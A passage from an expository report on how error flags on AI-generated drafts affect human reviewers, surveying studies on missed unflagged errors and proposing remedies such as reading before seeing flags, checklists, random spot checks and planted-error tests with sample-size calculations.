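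The experts rarely changed their ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI. When the AI's score was a planted error, they revised 21% of their ratings, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong score. Rating each video before seeing the AI's score may have protected them. A reviewer who sees the flags from the start has no earlier judgement to rely on.

Every item in this experiment had an AI score, so the experiment did not test whether experts would neglect items without one. It did show that experts can miss errors even without an AI to distract them. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, but the AI detected the mistake.

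### Expertise, responsibility and time pressure

Expertise helps people find errors. In the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests on average, while those with more than five years passed 52%. These figures combine results from all three displays, so they don't show which programmers benefited most from the highlights. In the older spell-checker experiment, flags hurt stronger students more than weaker ones. However, none of the experiments with professionals compared experts and beginners on the same unflagged errors.

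Professionals can also be experts at their job without knowing the subject of the work they are checking. One of the experts who watched the biology video said they did not know enough to judge the point about DNA. Such reviewers can look up a flagged claim, but they may have no reason to question an unflagged one.

None of these experiments varied how accountable participants were, so they give no direct evidence about the effect of responsibility. A translator whose name goes on a medical text may check it more carefully than one taking part in a study. Responsibility could also make people more cautious about flagged passages, since ignoring a warning that turns out to be right is harder to excuse than missing an unflagged error.

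Time pressure only partly explains why people concentrate on what is flagged. Tufano and colleagues' reviewers had no ten-minute limit, and those with GPT-4's comments spent an average of 56 minutes on programs of at most 528 lines, but they still commented mostly on the places GPT-4 had pointed out. The three programmers who fixed the highlighted zero and missed the special case had about three minutes left on average when they submitted their code.

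## How can reviewers be kept checking the unflagged part, and how can this be tested?

The most direct way to keep reviewers checking the unflagged part is to have them read the draft before they see the flags. Checklists can also help, particularly with missing content. Warning people about the software's mistakes has had little effect, and planting errors mostly makes them better at finding errors of the same kind. Almost all of this evidence comes from medical images, radiotherapy plans and laboratory experiments in which people search for letters of the alphabet, so a team that flags AI text should also test its own reviewers.

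### Marking the reliable parts too

Two-sided marking shows readers which parts the software considers reliable, so they don't have to guess what unmarked text means. But readers may then trust the "reliable" marks too much. TRUE stamps on news headlines worked well because each recorded a separate fact-check. In Patterson and Kunar's mammogram experiments, "Cancer Absent" meant only that the software had found nothing, and people missed more cancers when every image carried a verdict. They were also less willing to report a cancer on an image without a warning.

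A green mark is therefore useful only if it records a second check. If it meant only "not flagged", the reviewer would learn nothing new from it. In the earlier report with 200 claims, 185 are unflagged and 8 of those are wrong. Suppose a second program compares the unflagged claims with source documents and confirms 120 of them, including one that is wrong. The other 65 stay plain and contain 7 errors, so a plain claim now has a 10.8% chance of being wrong, slightly more than the 10% average for the whole report. The reviewer can then concentrate on 65 claims instead of 185.

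The second check takes time, and the errors it misses become harder to catch because they are marked green. Labeling a figure "matches page 4 of the contract" is safer than labeling it "correct", since a model can copy a figure accurately and still use it wrongly.

### Telling reviewers what the flagger misses

If reviewers trust unflagged text because they overestimate how much the flagging tool catches, telling them how much it misses should help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested such warnings in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers who searched mammograms for cancers. The software put red boxes on some images. Half the volunteers read that the boxes were very helpful, and the other half read a warning.

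The first experiment used a mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It made no measurable difference. In the second, the warning said the boxes were often wrong and told people to ignore them. People who read this warning missed fewer cancers when a box was in the wrong place, and still found the correctly marked ones about as often as the other group. But they did no better on images without a box.

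Half of the images in those two experiments contained something to find. When Kunar and Watson repeated the strong warning with cancers in only 10% of the images, it reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Errors in a good AI draft are also rare, so this result is more relevant. The benefit in the second experiment may also be overstated, because the comparison group was told to use the boxes.

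None of these warnings gave a miss rate. A number might work better, especially if it describes the unflagged text, as in "About 8 of the 185 unflagged claims in a report like this are wrong." Reviewers would learn much less from a recall of 60%, because they would also need to know how many errors the draft contained.

A single recall number can also mislead when recall varies between kinds of error. It would be more useful to tell reviewers that the flagger finds most wrong figures but few omissions. Such a notice is easy to display, but someone must first measure the recall. The notice probably won't be enough by itself, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could miss events and still overlooked 41% of those it missed.

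### Reading before the flags appear

If flags appear only after a reviewer has read the whole page, they cannot draw attention away from the unflagged part during that reading. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks were there from the start. US rules require radiologists to examine the mammogram before seeing the marks.

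Writing down doubts during the first reading probably also helps. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers recorded every abnormality before they opened the software's marks. A reviewer of an AI draft could similarly list suspicious claims before turning on the flags. The reviewer could then add flagged claims to the list, but would not be allowed to remove a claim because it was unflagged.

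Reviewers may still be careless on the first reading if they expect help afterwards, as in the "safety net" experiment described earlier. A team could try withholding the flags on a few drafts chosen at random, so that reviewers cannot count on a second pass. Nobody has shown that this works, and those drafts would lose the benefit of the flags.

This remedy only changes the order of work for a reviewer who would read the whole draft anyway, but it adds time for one who would otherwise go straight to the flags. If looking up 15 flagged claims takes 45 minutes and reading the draft takes 30, the second reviewer's job grows from 45 minutes to 75. The extra half hour is easy to justify for a court filing but not for an internal summary.

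### A separate prompt for missing content

Reviewers need a separate step to check for missing content, because there is no text to flag. Asking "Is the appeal deadline here?" gives a reviewer something specific to check, unlike asking "Is anything missing?"

Software also does better with specific questions, as in the fact-by-fact check of clinical notes described earlier. Another version of that check in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* flagged fewer of the incomplete notes (24.6%) but only 2.7% of the complete ones. Its flags name the missing fact, so a doctor can check it quickly. This version still misses most incomplete notes, especially when the note repeats the missing fact elsewhere.

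Checklists have also helped people find errors, though not always. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, planted errors in radiotherapy plans made by automated software. Eight physicists reviewed ten plans without a checklist and, two weeks later, ten others with one. In a second experiment, residents (physicists in training) had either a shorter checklist or none. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* reports a test of a full checklist in a search for several kinds of object at once. McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, had 14 radiographers interpret five X-ray examinations with AI help, then the same five with both AI help and a checklist.

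| Experiment | Measure | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nealon and colleagues, physicists | Planted errors found | 68% | 88% |
| Nealon and colleagues, residents | Planted errors found | 53% | 70% |
| *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* | Targets missed, for broad categories such as "fruit" | 30% or more | About 18% |
| McLaughlin and colleagues | Correct diagnoses | 73% | 67% |

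The physicists always used the checklist second, so practice may explain part of their improvement. The residents' result does not have that problem, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Several people in the checklist group also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The fall in the last row was not significant either, and it comes from three radiographers who changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones. McLaughlin and colleagues used only examinations that the AI had diagnosed correctly, so their study could not show whether the checklist helps radiographers catch AI mistakes.

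Most of the physicists found their 90-item checklist too long, so Nealon and colleagues cut it to 18 items for the residents. Participants reported that the checklist did not lengthen their reviews. In the object search, however, the full checklist made people much slower. *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students* reports that students found about three more abnormalities across 13 chest X-rays with a checklist, but considered it time-consuming.

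A checklist cannot replace knowledge of the subject. One planted error left part of the area that needed treatment without the intended dose. With the checklist, all the physicists found this error, but only 17% of the residents did.

A short list works best when it names things that drafts often leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI-written notes most often omit patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, and suggests that doctors look for these specifically. The paralegal's list might include deadlines, the controlling precedent and the other side's best argument. Reviewers also need the source material. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* recommends giving doctors access to the original records, because doctors find missing information harder to detect than invented information.

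### Checking some unflagged claims at random

A team can require reviewers to look up a few unflagged claims in every draft, which the software picks at random. Over many drafts, the results of these checks show how often the flagger misses an error.

Checking unflagged claims at random is a poor way to catch errors in any single draft. If 8 of 185 unflagged claims are wrong, looking up five at random takes 15 minutes, at three minutes each, and has only about a 20% chance of finding an error. A reviewer who wants to catch errors should check the claims that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong, such as every deadline.

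Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The simulated reviewers first checked the AI's flags and then moved on to unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rated riskiest. Choosing cases by risk alone cost about seven times as much as this approach under the main assumptions.

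In that simulation, reviewers never searched a flagged case for further errors, which let them cover more cases but meant they missed some unflagged errors. The figures also rest on the assumptions that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the files and that 80% of its flags are correct. No real reviewers took part, so the simulation cannot show whether flags would change how carefully they search.

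### Planted errors with feedback

Airports keep baggage screeners alert with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise rarely receive. Airports also use the results to measure performance. In the United States, screeners who fall below a set standard must take further training.

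Becker and colleagues cite research that found threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can learn little about which versions work best.

Their own experiments, in which students searched for letters, show that the benefit can be limited. In one experiment, people looked for two letters, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, all the planted targets were of one kind, and there was no benefit for the other kind.

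Eye tracking suggests why. With planted targets, people did not inspect significantly more of each image, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the most common planted target. Errors planted in AI drafts should therefore be the kinds the flagger misses. Planting more invented names would help little if the flagger already finds those but misses wrong deadlines.

Feedback is probably worth giving, although the planted targets helped even without it. People who received feedback found 75.1% of the targets overall, compared with 68.0% for people who didn't. These averages include the part of the session without planted targets, so the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

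Using this method on text would take many planted errors. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the planted images raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. To raise the error rate among the 185 unflagged claims from 4.3% to even 10%, a team would have to plant ten or eleven errors in every report. Reviewers would then spend much of their time correcting planted errors.

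A few planted errors are still useful for measurement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents to detect when a user's judgement is getting worse. With text, a planted error could also reach a client, because a false deadline stays in the document until somebody removes it, whereas a fictional bomb disappears from the screen. A team should therefore plant errors only in copies, or have software restore the original text before anyone can send it.

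### How much should the software flag?

Lowering the flagging threshold raises recall and makes a missing flag better evidence that a passage is correct. It also adds false flags, which take up the reviewer's time. The table shows both effects for the 2,000 passages from Zhang and colleagues' experiment described at the start.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 291 | 438 |
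| Errors flagged | 226 | about 282 |
| False flags | 65 | about 156 |
| Errors left unflagged | 147 | about 91 |
| Chance that an unflagged passage is wrong | 8.6% | 5.8% |

The lower threshold adds 147 flags, of which about 56 mark real errors, so the reviewer checks between two and three extra passages for each additional error found. Checking unflagged passages at random at the higher threshold would take about 12 checks per error. With the lookup and repair times used earlier (three and ten minutes), the extra flags are worth checking if a missed error would waste more than about 18 minutes.

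If a reviewer catches 90% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged errors, the higher threshold leads to about 248 corrections. The lower threshold leads to about 254, even if the reviewer stops reading the unflagged passages. But if the extra false flags make the reviewer less careful and they catch only 80% of flagged errors, the reviewer must also catch about 24% of unflagged errors to do as well as before.

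If the reviewer has time for only 291 checks, however, the higher threshold catches more errors. Those checks cover every flag at that threshold, including all 226 flagged errors. With the lower threshold, checking 291 of the 438 flags in random order would catch only about 187 errors. The software should therefore show the most doubtful passages first, so that a reviewer who runs out of time skips only the least useful flags.

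When mammography software marks too much, radiologists may reject most of the marks or want to recall more women without cancer. Nover and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. In the Italian experiment by Ciatto and colleagues, the software placed an average of 2.8 marks per case, and the share of women without cancer whom radiologists wanted to recall rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. The readings with marks always came second, so the marks may not explain the whole increase.

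### A test with planted errors

To find out whether flags make its reviewers miss more errors, a team can plant errors in drafts and randomly assign reviewers to one of three groups. One group sees no flags, another sees the flagger's real flags, and a third sees the same number of flags in random places. Everyone reviews the same drafts with the same instructions and time limit.

The team should first plant the errors and then run the flagger on the altered drafts. Errors that it marks become the flagged errors, and those it misses become the unflagged ones. This makes the unflagged errors typical of what the flagger actually misses. The random flags must avoid these errors too, so that all three groups see them unflagged.

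The main result is how often each group detects these same unflagged errors. If detection falls with both real and random flags, the marks probably distract reviewers or use up their time. If it falls only with real flags, reviewers are more likely relying on a flagger they have found useful. The random flags do not separate these explanations perfectly, because reviewers may soon notice that those flags are worthless and ignore them.

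It is hard to plant errors that make a good test. Litvak's first set was too easy even though it drew on a list of 62 types of error. Reviewers might also notice that a planted sentence doesn't fit the text around it before they notice the error. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people judged 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers, and thought that 34% did not fit with the neighbouring sentences.

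Deleting something cleanly is just as difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes passed the study's checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Real mistakes that colleagues or clients found in earlier drafts are a better source of planted errors than invented ones. Someone who knows the subject should confirm that each planted error is wrong and that a reviewer could find it with the material provided. A small trial without flags can then identify errors that everyone or no one finds, which should be removed because they cannot show a difference between groups.

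The test should also record three other results:

- **Total errors caught.** Flags may help overall even if reviewers miss more unflagged errors. If the test contains more unflagged errors than real drafts do, the team must adjust the total to match the flagger's real recall.
- **False corrections.** A reviewer who changes correct text because of a false flag has made the draft worse.
- **Time.** A display that saves an hour may be worth a small loss in detection, which the team cannot judge without measuring both.

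Adjusting the total can change whether flags appear to help. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without flags, and with flags they catch 90% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged ones. If the test has equal numbers of flagged and unflagged errors, flags raise the total from 50% to 60%. But if the flagger finds only 30% of errors in normal work, the total there would be 48%, slightly worse than without flags.

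Counting errors is a better test of reviewers' checking than asking how confident they feel. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

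### How many reviewers does the test need?

Suppose reviewers detect 50% of the unflagged errors without flags, and the team wants to be able to notice a fall to 40%. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size), the number of judgements needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

One judgement here means one reviewer either finding or missing one unflagged error.

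This formula assumes that the judgements are independent, which they are not if each reviewer contributes several, because a careful reviewer will find more errors than a careless one. If each reviewer judges m errors and the correlation between judgements by the same person is ρ, the team must multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the test needs about 655 judgements per group, or 82 reviewers.

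Larger effects need far fewer people. The table gives the number of reviewers per group, again with a correlation of 0.1.

| Fall in detection | 8 unflagged errors each | 20 unflagged errors each |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | 82 | 56 |
| From 50% to 35% | 36 | 25 |
| From 50% to 30% | 20 | 14 |

Giving each reviewer more errors reduces the number of reviewers needed, but with this correlation the first row would still need at least 39, however many errors each person was given. Reviewers would also become suspicious of drafts with 20 planted errors and might read them more carefully than usual.

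These numbers are much larger than those in most of the experiments with professionals. The translation study by Sarti and colleagues compared unflagged errors using only 18 judgements per group, so even a large effect could have gone undetected.

A team with only 40 reviewers could leave out the group with random flags and look for a fall of 20 percentage points. A non-significant result would not prove that flags are harmless, because even with 82 reviewers per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way. The errors also need to vary, because a test with eight errors can show how flags affect the review of those eight, but not how reviewers would handle very different ones.

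### Estimating what slips through in live use

A planted-error test shows how reviewers respond to flags, but not how many real errors the flagger misses in everyday work. To estimate that, a team can thoroughly check a random sample of unflagged claims from many drafts. Lawyers run a similar check, called an elusion test, when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant.

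If the checker finds no errors in 300 sampled claims, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When n sampled claims contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly two wrong claims, on average, among the 185 unflagged ones in each report.

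The sample will often contain errors. If 13 of the 300 claims are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 7.3%.

The team can then estimate the flagger's recall. Suppose it produces 20 reports a month like the one in the example, with 3,700 unflagged claims in total, and reviewers confirm 240 flagged errors. An error rate of 4.3% implies about 160 unflagged errors, so recall is 240 out of 400, or 60%. The confidence interval for the error rate gives a recall between about 47% and 72%. Checking 300 claims at three minutes each takes 15 hours, but the team can spread this over several months.

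The timing of the sample also matters. Sampling drafts before review measures the errors the flagger missed, while sampling finished documents measures the errors both the flagger and the reviewer missed. If the error rate falls from 4.3% before review to 2.6% afterwards, reviewers are catching about 40% of the unflagged errors. Both rates are uncertain, so a reliable comparison would need larger samples.

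The checker has to go back to the sources instead of rereading the draft. State auditors do this for the food assistance programme that Chohlas-Wood describes. Each month they interview a random sample of households again and collect new information, which can reveal undeclared income. If a checker catches only 80% of the errors in a sample, finding none in 300 claims puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%.

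To find missing content, the team needs to choose some whole drafts at random and have somebody compare them with the source material, using a list of what each draft should contain. Checking a sample of claims cannot reveal omissions, because the software can only sample claims that are in the draft.
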